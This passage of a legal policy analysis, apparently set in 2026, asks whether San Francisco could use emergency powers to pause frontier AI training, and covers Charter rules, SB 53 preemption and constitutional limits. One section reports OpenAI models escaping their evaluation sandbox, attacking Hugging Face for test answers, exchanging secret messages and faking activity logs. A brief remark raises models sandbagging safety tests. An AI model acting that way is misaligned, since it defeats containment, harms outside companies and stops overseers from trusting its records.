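Another problem for the protesters under the Charter is that AI risk is not obviously unforeseen. In the streetcar case, Knight adopted a dictionary definition of an emergency as an "unforeseen occurrence or combination of circumstances" requiring immediate action. Stop AI has been protesting about AI risk since 2024, and Stop the AI Race was outside Google DeepMind in September 2025. A company's lawyer could use this history to show that the city had known about the danger for years and had time to pass an ordinary law.

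Judges have rejected a San Francisco emergency for a similar reason. In 1910, the supervisors exceeded the Charter's limit on taxes by citing an emergency caused by the 1906 earthquake and fire. Rouse (1976), in *Verreos v. City and County of San Francisco*, recounts that a court later rejected this claim because an emergency could not rest on conditions that the city had known about, or could have discovered, two years earlier.

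I don't think this settles the matter against the protesters. Circumstances changed quickly in 2026, when models broke into outside companies and the heads of leading labs called for a slowdown. A combination of circumstances can be new even if the general danger is old. In 1944, the supervisors had set beginners' pay on the streetcars months before August, so the mayor could have noticed the wage problem earlier, but he learned only in August how many workers would leave. The prison ruling also helps, because the judges upheld the Governor's proclamation even though one officer had called the overcrowding "chronic" and said it had not changed noticeably for months. But the judges were applying the state Act, which doesn't contain the word "unforeseen".

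Under the Charter, the protesters don't have to show that San Francisco would need help from Oakland, but they do have to explain why a long-standing worry now needs immediate action. The state Act is easier to apply to a long-standing danger, but they have to show that the city is likely to need outside help. A proclamation that relied on both laws would be safest if it concentrated on recent evidence of dangerous cyberattacks and put less emphasis on human extinction.

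The Board can use the word "emergency" without meeting either test. In February 2019 it declared a climate emergency by resolution. Climate Emergency Declaration's *San Francisco declares a climate emergency* reports that in the resolution, the Board told the city's environment department to report within 100 days on ways to cut carbon emissions. Supervisors could adopt a similar resolution about AI. It would use the protesters' phrase, but it would not amount to the mayor proclaiming a local emergency.

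### How a court would check the finding

The companies would almost certainly sue if the city used an emergency declaration to stop their work, and a judge would not simply accept the mayor's claim that an emergency existed. Rouse's decision arose from a strike by San Francisco's police and firefighters in August 1975. The supervisors unanimously rejected a 13.05 percent raise that Mayor Joseph Alioto had negotiated with the unions. Alioto then declared an emergency and approved the raise himself. Nick Verreos, a local taxpayer, sued to stop the raise.

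The city's lawyers argued that the courts could not question Alioto's judgment that an emergency existed. The Court of Appeal disagreed. The Charter gave the mayor special powers "in case of" an emergency, so an emergency had to exist, and a judge had to decide from the evidence whether one did. If the mayor honestly but mistakenly believed there was an emergency, his proclamation would still be invalid. The supervisors' declaration of an emergency was not enough either, since both they and the mayor could be wrong. If only a few officers had gone on strike and the city still had adequate protection, a judge might have found no emergency.

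Alioto won anyway, because Verreos had sworn in his own complaint that the strikes caused "almost a complete cessation of police and fire protection". Verreos later offered to prove that 42 percent of the fire department had been available at the height of the strike and that the city had handled every emergency adequately. The judges held him to his original account and said that, on those facts, a trial could have ended only in Alioto's favor.

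OpenAI and Anthropic could be embarrassed in a similar way. Their chief executives had publicly asked for a slowdown, and Anthropic had warned its investors about catastrophe at length. The comparison with Verreos is inexact, because a party's sworn complaint can bind it in a lawsuit, while an essay or an investor document would usually just be evidence. Companies also disclose risks they consider unlikely, partly to protect themselves if investors sue. But a lawyer who told the court there was no serious danger would have to explain why the client had said otherwise.

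Judges also start by assuming that officials had adequate grounds for finding an emergency, so a challenger would have to show that the facts were false or did not support the finding. The mayor might not have to recite each part of the legal test. In the prison case, the judges found it sufficient that the Governor had described circumstances from which they could infer a likely need for help. San Francisco would still have to describe such circumstances, and merely quoting frightening forecasts would probably not be enough.

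For the dispatch attack, a judge could look at the number of missed calls, the length of the outage and the help other counties sent. A judge would have much less clear evidence in a trial over AI risk. Krueger could testify for the city that safety tests don't work, and the companies could call researchers who think his forecast is far too high. Neither side could cite a previous case of humanity losing control of AI. The trial over the streetcar workers' pay took two weeks, and this one would surely take longer.

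Much would depend on the trial judge, because an appeal court would normally accept the judge's view of the facts if fair-minded people could draw different conclusions from the evidence. The city could therefore win on evidence that many experts found unconvincing, or lose even if the protesters turned out to be right. Appeal judges would still decide for themselves what the Act and the Charter mean, including whether a need for outside help that might arise years later is "likely" enough to count.

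## Who can declare a local emergency, and what powers does it give?

In San Francisco, the mayor proclaims a local emergency, and the proclamation lapses after seven days unless the Board of Supervisors ratifies it. This process would finish well before any trial over an AI emergency. Most of the resulting powers concern the city's own staff, contracts and money, but the protesters needed the power to issue orders that bind private businesses. Under state law, the penalty for disobeying such an order is a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in jail, or both.

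### From proclamation to ratification

Under section 8630 of the California Government Code, only the governing body of a city or county, or an official it has designated by ordinance, can proclaim a local emergency. San Francisco has designated its mayor. The section doesn't require a written proclamation, but a mayor would need one in practice, because the supervisors must have a text to vote on and a judge would look in that text for the circumstances that led to the proclamation.

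State law then requires the Board to ratify the proclamation within seven days. The Charter also requires the Board's agreement to both the declaration and whatever the mayor does to meet the emergency, and he must seek it "as soon as is reasonably possible". That wording appears in San Francisco's *Strengthening Executive Branch Accountability Initiative Act*, the formal name of Measure F. A single vote on the declaration can satisfy both laws.

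Pearson and Russi advised that a proclamation ends at the close of the seventh day if the supervisors have not voted on it, but that no law sets a deadline for their vote on the mayor's orders. While the emergency lasts, an order stays in force until the supervisors accept or reject it. If they ratified the proclamation, the mayor could therefore keep a pause on AI development in place for weeks before they voted on the pause itself.

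The supervisors can accept some of the mayor's actions and reject others, but they can't rewrite any of them. Suppose Lurie issued an order that told city departments to prepare for a cyberattack and told the labs to stop training new models for six months. The Board could keep the preparations and reject the pause, but it could not shorten the pause to three months. It would have to reject the pause and hope that Lurie ordered a shorter one. The mayor could not veto the Board's decision, because the Board acts by motion and his veto covers only ordinances and resolutions.

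If an emergency had been proclaimed on the day of the march, the supervisors would have had to vote on it quickly. Tuesday, September 22, would have been a convenient date, since supervisors introduced legislation that day. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Agenda* (2026) for November 3 also lists a regular meeting on a Tuesday, at 2 p.m.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thursday, September 17 | Lurie proclaims a local emergency and issues his first order. Both take effect, and he asks the Board to concur. |
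| Friday, September 18 | The Board's clerk puts the proclamation and the order on Tuesday's agenda. |
| Tuesday, September 22 | The Board votes on the proclamation and on each action in the order. |
| Thursday, September 24 | The seven days run out. If the Board has not ratified the proclamation, it lapses at the end of the day. |
| Tuesday, November 3 | The Board carries out its first review at a regular meeting. |
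| Monday, November 16 | This is the last day for the first review, counting 60 days from the proclamation. |
| Saturday, January 2, 2027 | This is the last day for the second review if the first took place on November 3. |

The Charter waives the Board's normal notice and agenda rules for these votes. If the emergency keeps some supervisors away, a majority of those immediately available can concur. These exceptions would matter after an earthquake, but an AI emergency proclaimed on a Thursday would have left the clerk enough time to give the usual 72 hours' notice before the Tuesday meeting.

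Section 8630 doesn't address whether a mayor could proclaim the same emergency again on the eighth day. A mayor who did so would have trouble defending it in court, because the Charter allows the mayor to respond to an emergency only with the Board's concurrence.

### Review and termination

The Board must review the need for the emergency at least once every 60 days. The California Government Code (2005) required more frequent reviews, at the governing body's regular meetings and no more than 21 days apart. The current section doesn't specify when the 60 days begin, so the cautious approach is to count from the proclamation. The section also doesn't make the emergency lapse if the Board misses a review, and it sets no limit on how long an emergency can last.

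Lurie's El Niño emergency fit well within this schedule. He declared it on October 23 and announced an extension 46 days later, on December 8, with more damaging storms expected that month (Jimenez Larios, 2026, *Mayor Lurie extends El Niño emergency, opens $500K fund for flood damage*).

The mayor can end an emergency under the Administrative Code, and the Board of Supervisors can end one by withdrawing its concurrence. State law requires the Board to end it "at the earliest possible date that conditions warrant". Some emergencies end almost immediately. On September 11, 2001, Mayor Willie Brown declared one for limited purposes, including closing courts and public schools. A single Board motion covered the declaration, the mayor's actions and the termination.

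An AI emergency would have no such obvious end. If the peril is that nobody can reliably control the most capable models, it would last until researchers find a way to do so, which could take decades. The Board would have to keep deciding whether conditions had improved enough to end the emergency. The companies could lobby the supervisors before each review, and the emergency would end the first time the protesters failed to keep a majority.

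### Can the Board act without the mayor?

State law appears to let San Francisco's supervisors declare an emergency without the mayor's agreement, because section 8630 lets the governing body proclaim one itself. Supervisors in San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, used this power on October 20 so that the county's emergency department could prepare for El Niño with fewer bureaucratic hurdles (Cannestra, 2026, *San Mateo County declares El Niño state of emergency*). But San Mateo County has no mayor, so its declaration doesn't show what would happen if a mayor disagreed.

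San Francisco's laws put the mayor in charge. *Board of Supervisors Role in Emergency Response* (2020), a report the supervisors requested from the San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst, compared how the city divides emergency powers with how four California counties and the state's four other "strong mayor" cities do, where the mayor runs the executive branch. In those cities, the mayor or someone the mayor appoints can declare an emergency. In three of the four counties, the power belongs to an administrator appointed by the county board. In Alameda County, the elected sheriff can use it when the board isn't in session. The analysts concluded that San Francisco's emergency laws were more like those of the cities.

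I think the Board could probably still proclaim an emergency, since designating the mayor gave him that power without clearly taking it from the Board. But it would gain little from doing so against his wishes. Mayor Lurie could veto a resolution, and supporters would then need eight of the eleven votes to override him. Even if they succeeded, he would still direct the city's departments. Section 8634 of the California Government Code allows a governing body to issue emergency orders itself, but San Francisco has given that job to the mayor, so the companies would have another argument against the Board's orders in court. Supervisors with eight votes would do better to pass an emergency ordinance, a temporary law that doesn't require a proclaimed local emergency.

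### The powers that a declaration opens

A valid declaration gives the city the following powers. The first four help it organise its own response and get help from other governments, and the last three can impose duties on private people and businesses.

| Power | Legal source |
|---|---|
| Direct the staff and resources of any city department | Charter 3.100(14); Administrative Code 7.6 |
| Bypass city contracting rules and move money between departments | Charter 3.100(14) |
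| Receive mutual aid from other local governments and from state agencies | Government Code 8631–8633 |
| Request state and federal disaster assistance | Administrative Code 7.6; California Disaster Assistance Act |
| Buy vital supplies, or commandeer them if the need is immediate | Administrative Code 7.6 |
| Subpoena witnesses and records to establish damage to the city | Government Code 8643 |
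| Issue orders to protect life and property, including curfews | Government Code 8634; Administrative Code 7.6 |

The El Niño emergency is a good example of the first two. *SF Mayor Declares Local Emergency to Allow For Increased El Niño Preparedness* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that it let departments including Public Works, the port, the airport and the transport agency skip certain contracting requirements to buy flood barriers, pumps and generators more quickly. Lurie could also move money between and within departments, according to KQED's *San Francisco Declares Local Emergency in Preparation for Historic El Niño*. The mayor can also call on any city officer or employee. The proclamation for the January 2023 storms let the city activate its employees as disaster service workers, according to *City Issues Retroactive Local Proclamation of Emergency*, from the San Francisco Mayor's Office.

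Under an AI proclamation, the city could use these powers to buy a backup dispatch system, hire security specialists or move staff to the hospitals' computer departments. These measures would be sensible preparation for an attack by AI agents. Lurie could declare this kind of emergency in response to the protesters without requiring the labs to stop or change their frontier development.

Mutual aid doesn't require a local proclamation, according to the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), although Pearson and Russi give the authority to provide it as an example of what expires if the Board fails to ratify one. Direct state assistance and Red Cross help don't require one either, according to Cal OES's *Proclamation Process*. Oakland could therefore send fire engines after an attack on San Francisco's dispatch center before the mayor had proclaimed an emergency.

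The declaration matters more for money, because the city needs one to request state or federal disaster assistance. It has to apply for state assistance within ten days of the disaster and include an estimate of the damage. Cal OES can then pay to repair public facilities, and if the governor also proclaims an emergency, the money can cover emergency work and measures against future damage. The City and County of San Francisco's *Designation of Agents Authorized to Obtain Disaster and Emergency Assistance Funding* (2026) already authorises the head of the city's emergency department, the controller and the deputy controller to apply. If the emergency were Anthropic training a model, rather than a destructive cyberattack, they would have no damage to report.

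### Orders to private people and businesses

Section 8634 lets the city issue orders "necessary to provide for the protection of life and property" during a local emergency. These can include a curfew within set boundaries where public order and safety require one. The city must put its orders in writing and publicise them widely, so a private phone call from Mayor Lurie to OpenAI's Sam Altman would not qualify as an order.

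Emergency orders to businesses are fairly common. During COVID, San Francisco's mayor used supplements to the emergency proclamation to impose a moratorium on evictions, which stopped private landlords from carrying out evictions that the law had previously allowed. Supporters of the AI pause can fairly cite this as a precedent. The moratorium was easier to justify, though, because tenants were losing income in a disaster already under way, and a family evicted during an epidemic might have to move in with others and spread the disease.

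An order must be connected to the emergency, and the three laws describe that connection differently. Section 8634 requires that the order be "necessary" to protect life and property. The Administrative Code covers rules on matters "reasonably related" to protecting life and property "as affected by such emergency", which is easier to satisfy. The Charter allows whatever the mayor "may deem necessary to meet the emergency". This seems to let the mayor decide what is necessary, but judges have refused to take a mayor's word that an emergency exists, and they would probably not defer to him on this either.

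Suppose AI agents have disabled the dispatch center. The mayor could order hospitals to disconnect infected computers, since that would help stop the attack. If a model running at Anthropic were carrying out the attack, an order to shut down that model would also be directly connected to the emergency. An order for OpenAI to stop developing an unrelated model would not be, and neither would a rent freeze.

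A proclamation about a cyberattack would be fairly easy to justify but would support only narrow orders. To support the general pause the protesters want, the proclamation would have to name frontier development itself as the peril, and that is the finding most likely to fail the state definition. Even an order clearly connected to the emergency could run into other limits, including state and federal law.

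The power to take property is of limited use to the protesters. The mayor can obtain vital supplies that the city lacks and needs to protect life and property, and can commandeer them if the need is immediate, but the city must pay the owner fair value. This power suits equipment such as generators and pumps. Taking a lab's computers just to keep the lab from using them would stretch the meaning of "supplies", and the city would owe an enormous sum.

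The mayor's power to command people is also narrower than the Charter suggests. The Charter lets him "command the aid of other persons", but under the Administrative Code he can require help from ordinary citizens only when the governor has proclaimed a state of emergency in the city or there is a state of war emergency. In a purely local emergency, he can command only city officers and employees, so Lurie could not use this power to make Anthropic's engineers inspect the city's computers.

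The power to issue subpoenas could be more valuable. Section 8643 of the California Government Code requires the governing body to determine the damage to the city, its personnel and its property, and lets it compel witnesses to attend and produce records for that purpose. After an attack, the supervisors could demand an AI company's logs to find out which city systems its model had entered. Before any damage occurred, the companies would have a good argument that there was nothing to investigate under this section.

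### The penalty for disobeying an order

Anyone who refuses or willfully neglects to obey a lawful order commits a misdemeanor under section 8665 of the California Government Code. The maximum penalty is a $1,000 fine, six months in jail, or both. The section doesn't set a higher fine for large companies or add a new fine for each day of a violation.

The fine would make no difference to a company as rich as Anthropic, but jail could matter more to people who ran a training project in defiance of an order. An executive who ignored a pause could in theory be jailed for much longer than the two weeks that Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI received for her protest at OpenAI. But a prosecutor would first have to bring the case and prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The city would more likely ask a judge for an injunction, because a company that disobeys a court risks being held in contempt.

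A defendant could also argue that the order was invalid and therefore not "lawful." Section 8665 applies to orders issued under the Emergency Services Act, so the state penalty might not apply if AI risk met the Charter's looser test but not the state definition. The city would then have to look for a penalty in its own laws. A mayor who wanted to enforce a pause would therefore have a strong reason to try to meet the state definition as well.

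### Health emergencies and the governor's powers

The county health officer can declare a separate local health emergency. The California Health and Safety Code requires ratification within seven days, as for a local emergency, but the Board must review a health emergency every 30 days instead of every 60. Software can't trigger one, because the threat has to come from a disease or a dangerous substance. If someone used AI to design a virus and released it, the health officer could declare an emergency over the virus, and most of the resulting orders would concern infected people and places.

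The health officer's orders don't need the Board's concurrence, so they may appeal to campaigners facing reluctant supervisors. Pearson and Russi also describe a power to take preventive measures against "any public health hazard" during a local emergency. A campaigner could argue that an AI system capable of shutting down hospitals is such a hazard. That might support an order to protect the hospitals' equipment, but halting AI research would be a very ambitious use of a public health power. Either the mayor and the Board would first have to create the local emergency, or the health officer would have to find a disease or dangerous substance.

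The governor's state of emergency is for larger disasters that require the combined forces of at least one mutual aid region, which covers two or more counties. A mayor can request a proclamation, and the governor can also act without a request after finding that local authority is inadequate. The Board of Supervisors does not vote on the proclamation.

A governor's declaration would add substantial powers. Section 8627 of the California Code gives the governor complete authority over state agencies and the right to use all of the state's police power, meaning its general power to make rules for public health, safety and welfare, in the affected area. The governor can also suspend state laws that get in the way of the response, while a mayor can suspend only San Francisco's own rules. In a 2026 proclamation for Sonoma County after January storms, the Governor of California (2026) found that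 strict compliance with various statutes would "prevent, hinder, or delay" efforts to deal with the damage.

A statewide order from the governor could also apply to Google's main campus and Meta, which a San Francisco order would miss, but not to labs outside California. Lurie could have answered the protesters by asking the governor to act, which would have partly addressed the objection to a pause in a single city.

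But bringing in the governor would also be risky for them. *County Declared Local Emergency* (Deukmejian and Roche, 1979), an opinion from the state's attorney general, concluded that a county's emergency rules bind the cities inside it, and that when two governments' measures for the same emergency conflict, those of the government with the larger territory prevail. Courts don't have to follow an attorney general's opinion, though they usually give it weight. On this reasoning, a governor who wanted AI development to continue under new safety rules could replace San Francisco's pause with those rules, even if the mayor and all eleven supervisors objected.

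## Could an emergency order stop OpenAI and Anthropic from developing models?

Probably not for long. Suppose that Mayor Lurie had proclaimed a valid local emergency, the supervisors had ratified it and the governor had stayed out of the matter. Lurie could then have issued an order of one sentence:

"During this local emergency, no company may train a frontier AI model, or direct the training of one, from any place in the City and County of San Francisco."

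OpenAI and Anthropic would have gone to court within days to block an emergency order. Their best argument would have been that SB 53, a state law, bars cities from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Federal law would have given them little help. Even if the order had survived in court, the companies could have continued much of the work by directing it from outside the city.

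### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires AI companies to disclose what they are doing about the gravest risks, but it doesn't let anyone stop them from training a model. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

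A large developer has to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework explains how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company also publishes a report with each new model and sends Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

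Each company largely decides what goes into its framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. Breaking the law can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, a thousand times the maximum fine for disobeying an emergency order. But only the state attorney general can sue for the money, so San Francisco could not have sued over an accusation against OpenAI that Fortune (2026) reported in February. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused the company of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required.

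Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, came closer to what the protesters wanted. Kohler (2024) explained in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that the bill regulated model development and would have required companies to keep the ability to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The companies could tell a judge that California had considered controls on development and chosen transparency instead. But SB 1047 would not have imposed a pause either, so its veto is only weak evidence of what state officials thought about a pause.

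### Why OpenAI did not have to report its break-in

A break-in by OpenAI's models over the summer did not trigger SB 53's reporting rule. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept them in a sandbox, a closed set of computers whose only route to the internet was a service for fetching software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and got online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they reasoned that it might have the answers to their test. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

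A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Cal OES deputy director Jonathan Snow said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". According to the rough transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he also acknowledged that the public knew about the summer's incidents only because the companies had volunteered the information.

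Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Someone must be killed or injured after a model escapes control or an intruder accesses its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a catastrophic risk must materialize. The coverage consulted mentions no injuries from the Hugging Face attack and no damage close to $1 billion.

Even if no one is injured, a company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit that behavior, and KQED took the exemption to cover OpenAI's test. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, and faking logs is a different behavior. A state lawyer could argue that this part of the law is meant for agents that hide their tracks while attacking another company. Snow, however, testified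 before late August, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its report on the agents. A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the result, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report every security breach they are involved in.

The companies would quote Snow in court. They would argue that a mayor can't call the general danger an emergency when the state's own emergency office didn't count the Hugging Face attack as a critical incident. A city lawyer could answer that Snow was only applying a rule about when companies must file a report, and that an incident outside that rule isn't necessarily safe. Snow also told lawmakers that his office was still evaluating the thresholds, and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the attack.

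### Does the ban on local rules cover an emergency order?

SB 53 "preempts any rule, regulation, code, ordinance, or other law" that a local government adopts on or after January 1, 2025, if it is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and concerns their "management of catastrophic risk". Preemption means that a valid state or federal law displaces a conflicting local one. The clause lists cities, counties and any "city and county", which in California means only San Francisco. The California Legislature's summary of the bill repeats the clause almost word for word and adds no exception for emergencies.

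The clause probably covers emergency orders, even though it doesn't name them. An order that people can be jailed for violating is a rule in the ordinary sense, "other law" is a very broad phrase, and SB 53 requires judges to interpret the act liberally. A city lawyer could argue that emergency orders are exempt because they aren't listed, last only as long as the crisis, and rest on powers that existed decades before 2025. The age of those powers doesn't help the city, because the mayor would be adopting the order now.

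It would be better for the lawyer to argue that the order doesn't regulate risk management, which could be defined as testing models, writing frameworks and reporting incidents. SB 53 regulates those activities but doesn't address whether a company may train a model at all, so on this argument a city that stops the training isn't interfering with them. The companies would reply that declining to train a dangerous model is the most basic way of managing its risk. O'Melveny, a law firm, summarises the clause as preempting any local regulation of frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk, and a judge who read it that broadly would probably strike down the order.

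The city would need to show a terrible danger to justify halting two companies, but stronger proof of that danger would also make it clearer that the order concerns catastrophic risk. The city could instead cite smaller disasters. An attack on the dispatch center that killed 20 people would be an extreme peril, yet it would fall below SB 53's threshold of 50 people unless it seriously injured many others or destroyed a great deal of property. An order aimed only at attacks of that size might avoid the clause, but the city would then have to explain why it needed to stop all frontier training to prevent them when it could protect the dispatch center directly.

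The city's best argument is that lawmakers cannot have meant to leave a mayor powerless in a disaster. SB 53 requires a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority can be a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. It would be strange for the law to send that warning to the San Francisco police and then forbid the city to act on it. A judge would probably accept this argument for an order to shut down a model that was attacking the dispatch center. The argument is much weaker for a general pause lasting months, which closely resembles the ordinary regulation that lawmakers reserved for the state.

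The city could make two other arguments, but neither is likely to win. First, SB 53 describes its duties as "cumulative" with duties under other law, and the city could argue that these include duties imposed by an emergency order. But a judge is unlikely to read that general sentence as restoring the local rules that the preemption clause removes. Second, San Francisco's Charter gives it some independence from the state in purely municipal affairs, but training models that people use all over the world is unlikely to count as a municipal affair.

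Besides the clause, the companies could also rely on California's Constitution, which lets cities make rules only when these don't conflict with the state's general laws. Snow told lawmakers that SB 53 "boosts transparency rather than limiting AI development", and Brookings described California's approach as gathering evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. A freeze in San Francisco would go against that approach. State lawmakers were also still working on AI, and Newsom signed two more AI laws on September 9, eight days before the march, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One will require people who carry out certain AI audits to register with the state from 2029.

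AI companies could cite *Macias v. State of California*, a 1995 ruling by the state's Supreme Court, to challenge a city order that undercuts state policy. The state had sprayed the insecticide malathion over Southern California to kill fruit flies, under an emergency proclaimed by the governor. The court held that the insecticide's manufacturers had no duty to issue their own warnings to the public, partly because these could have interfered with the state's program. AI companies could argue that a city order would be at least as disruptive. But the case was about manufacturers' duty to warn the public, and it depended on a governor's emergency proclamation, which no governor has issued over AI.

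The preemption claim is also the quickest way to end the pause. A judge could decide it by reading the statute and the order, without hearing expert testimony on extinction risk. The companies could immediately ask for a temporary block, and if the judge thought they would probably win on SB 53, the order might be in force for only a few days.

### Federal law in December 2026

No federal statute in force in December 2026 clearly forbids the order, but the administration has tried to restrain the states through measures that are not statutes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement.

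The executive order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force to sue over state AI laws, on grounds that include the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025). It does not itself invalidate any state law, as another firm, Baker Botts, pointed out. The executive order is about state laws, but a city gets its powers from the state. Federal lawyers would have far more reason to challenge a ban on frontier training than a disclosure rule, and they would probably join the companies' lawsuit or bring their own.

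Nobody yet knows how well such a suit would do. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court ruled. In July the FTC proposed to declare that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC responded that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

Congress has come close to blocking state AI laws several times. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). A House draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). If it had passed and also covered cities, it would have overridden the order.

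By December, serious federal bills on frontier AI were under discussion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them and finds that none would preempt stronger state laws. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the federal government limit how fast a company's models improve. The Commerce Secretary would also gain the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, though most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect. Such orders would be much closer to what Trazzi wanted than anything a mayor can do, and they would apply in Texas as well as San Francisco.

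But none of these bills would save the city's order, because even if Congress lets stronger state laws stand, California could still limit what its cities regulate.

The order could also conflict with federal contracts. SB 53 does not apply when it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, but the one-sentence order has no such exception. If OpenAI were training a model for the military, the federal government would have its own reason to sue. The mayor could add a sentence making the same exception, but that would let some frontier training continue.

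### Limits in the Constitution

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states. Courts have inferred that states and cities may not discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The order would, if anything, favor outside firms, since it would stop two San Francisco companies and leave their rivals alone. The city could also cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* to show that a local law can have large effects elsewhere and still be valid. In that 2023 case, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs.

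The companies would turn to an older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law fails if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The city is vulnerable here because the benefits depend on whether the order reduces the danger. David Krueger's forecast works out to a risk of a little over 1 percent a month. If we assume for illustration that OpenAI and Anthropic account for half of that, stopping them completely for six months would lower the risk by about 3 percentage points, an enormous benefit. If they continued from Oakland, or a competitor took the lead, the benefit would be close to zero.

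Free speech is a less certain obstacle. The Supreme Court has treated the creation of information as speech, and the companies would argue that building a language model creates information. Trump's executive order also had the Commerce Department look for state AI laws that may conflict with the First Amendment, according to EPI's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*. The city would answer that it is regulating a dangerous industrial process, regardless of what the models output. Courts are more willing to uphold a rule of that kind if it serves an important purpose and doesn't restrict much more speech than it needs to.

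The words "or direct the training of one" are the weakest part of the order on this point. People direct training mostly by talking, so the order could make it a crime for a researcher to tell a colleague in another state what to try next. The mayor could limit the ban to starting or operating a training run, which would be easier to defend but also easier to get around.

Due process normally entitles a company to a hearing before the government shuts down its work, but an emergency can justify holding the hearing afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors stop work at a mine immediately if it endangered the public, as long as the owner could get a prompt review. San Francisco could copy that arrangement by giving each company a hearing within a few days.

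The companies could also demand compensation, because the Constitution forbids governments to take private property for public use without paying for it. A rule that makes property less profitable is usually not a taking. San Francisco's pandemic cap on delivery fees also cost companies money, and in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling their existing models during a pause, which helps the city's case. A judge would still consider how much they had lost and what their investors had reasonably expected. Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion, so a 1 percent loss would be $15 billion, roughly what San Francisco's government spends in a year. The city would probably win this argument if the pause were short, but the supervisors might not want to risk having to pay that much.

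### What counts as a frontier model?

People could be jailed for violating the order, so it must define clearly what it prohibits. The term "frontier AI model" is too vague. The easiest fix would be to use SB 53's definition and prohibit any training run of more than 10^26 operations.

This limit would not cover most of what worried the protesters. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026, that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic could therefore have obeyed the order and still produced most of its new models.

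Suppose a company trained last year's model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and has since found better methods. Its next model needs only 9 × 10^25 operations and is more capable. The order would forbid the company from repeating the old training run but allow the new one.

The mayor could lower the limit to 10^25 operations. If one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. That limit would exempt almost every university lab but could cover start-ups that are well behind the frontier. Better methods would also let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so the mayor would have to keep lowering the limit.

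The city could also use Kaplan's figures to argue against preemption. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, and a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations isn't one. An order that covered only these smaller models would arguably fall outside the ban on local rules. But San Francisco would then be forbidding the smaller runs while the largest ones continued, which is hard to defend as a response to an emergency. The companies could add that state lawmakers had considered smaller models, writing in SB 53's opening findings that these might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

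A limit based on ability would be closer to the protesters' purpose. The order could forbid a company from training any model that beats its best released model on a list of tests. But nobody can know a model's score until the company has at least partly trained it. Krueger's complaint about safety tests also applies, since a model might deliberately underperform. A company could also train a model that did worse on the listed tests and better at everything else.

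### Training from outside the city

OpenAI and Anthropic do their large training runs in data centers outside San Francisco. Amazon built a complex for Anthropic in Indiana, and OpenAI uses one in Abilene, Texas. California's Constitution lets a city enforce its rules only "within its limits", so the mayor cannot shut down the computers in either place. The order therefore applies to people who direct the training from the city.

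People can move much more easily than data centers or the other buildings that the city controls through zoning. An engineer who lives in Oakland could start a training run from home, and both companies have offices in other cities, including New York and London. A manager in one of those offices could take formal charge of the next model while colleagues in San Francisco worked on products, customer support and research that stopped just short of training.

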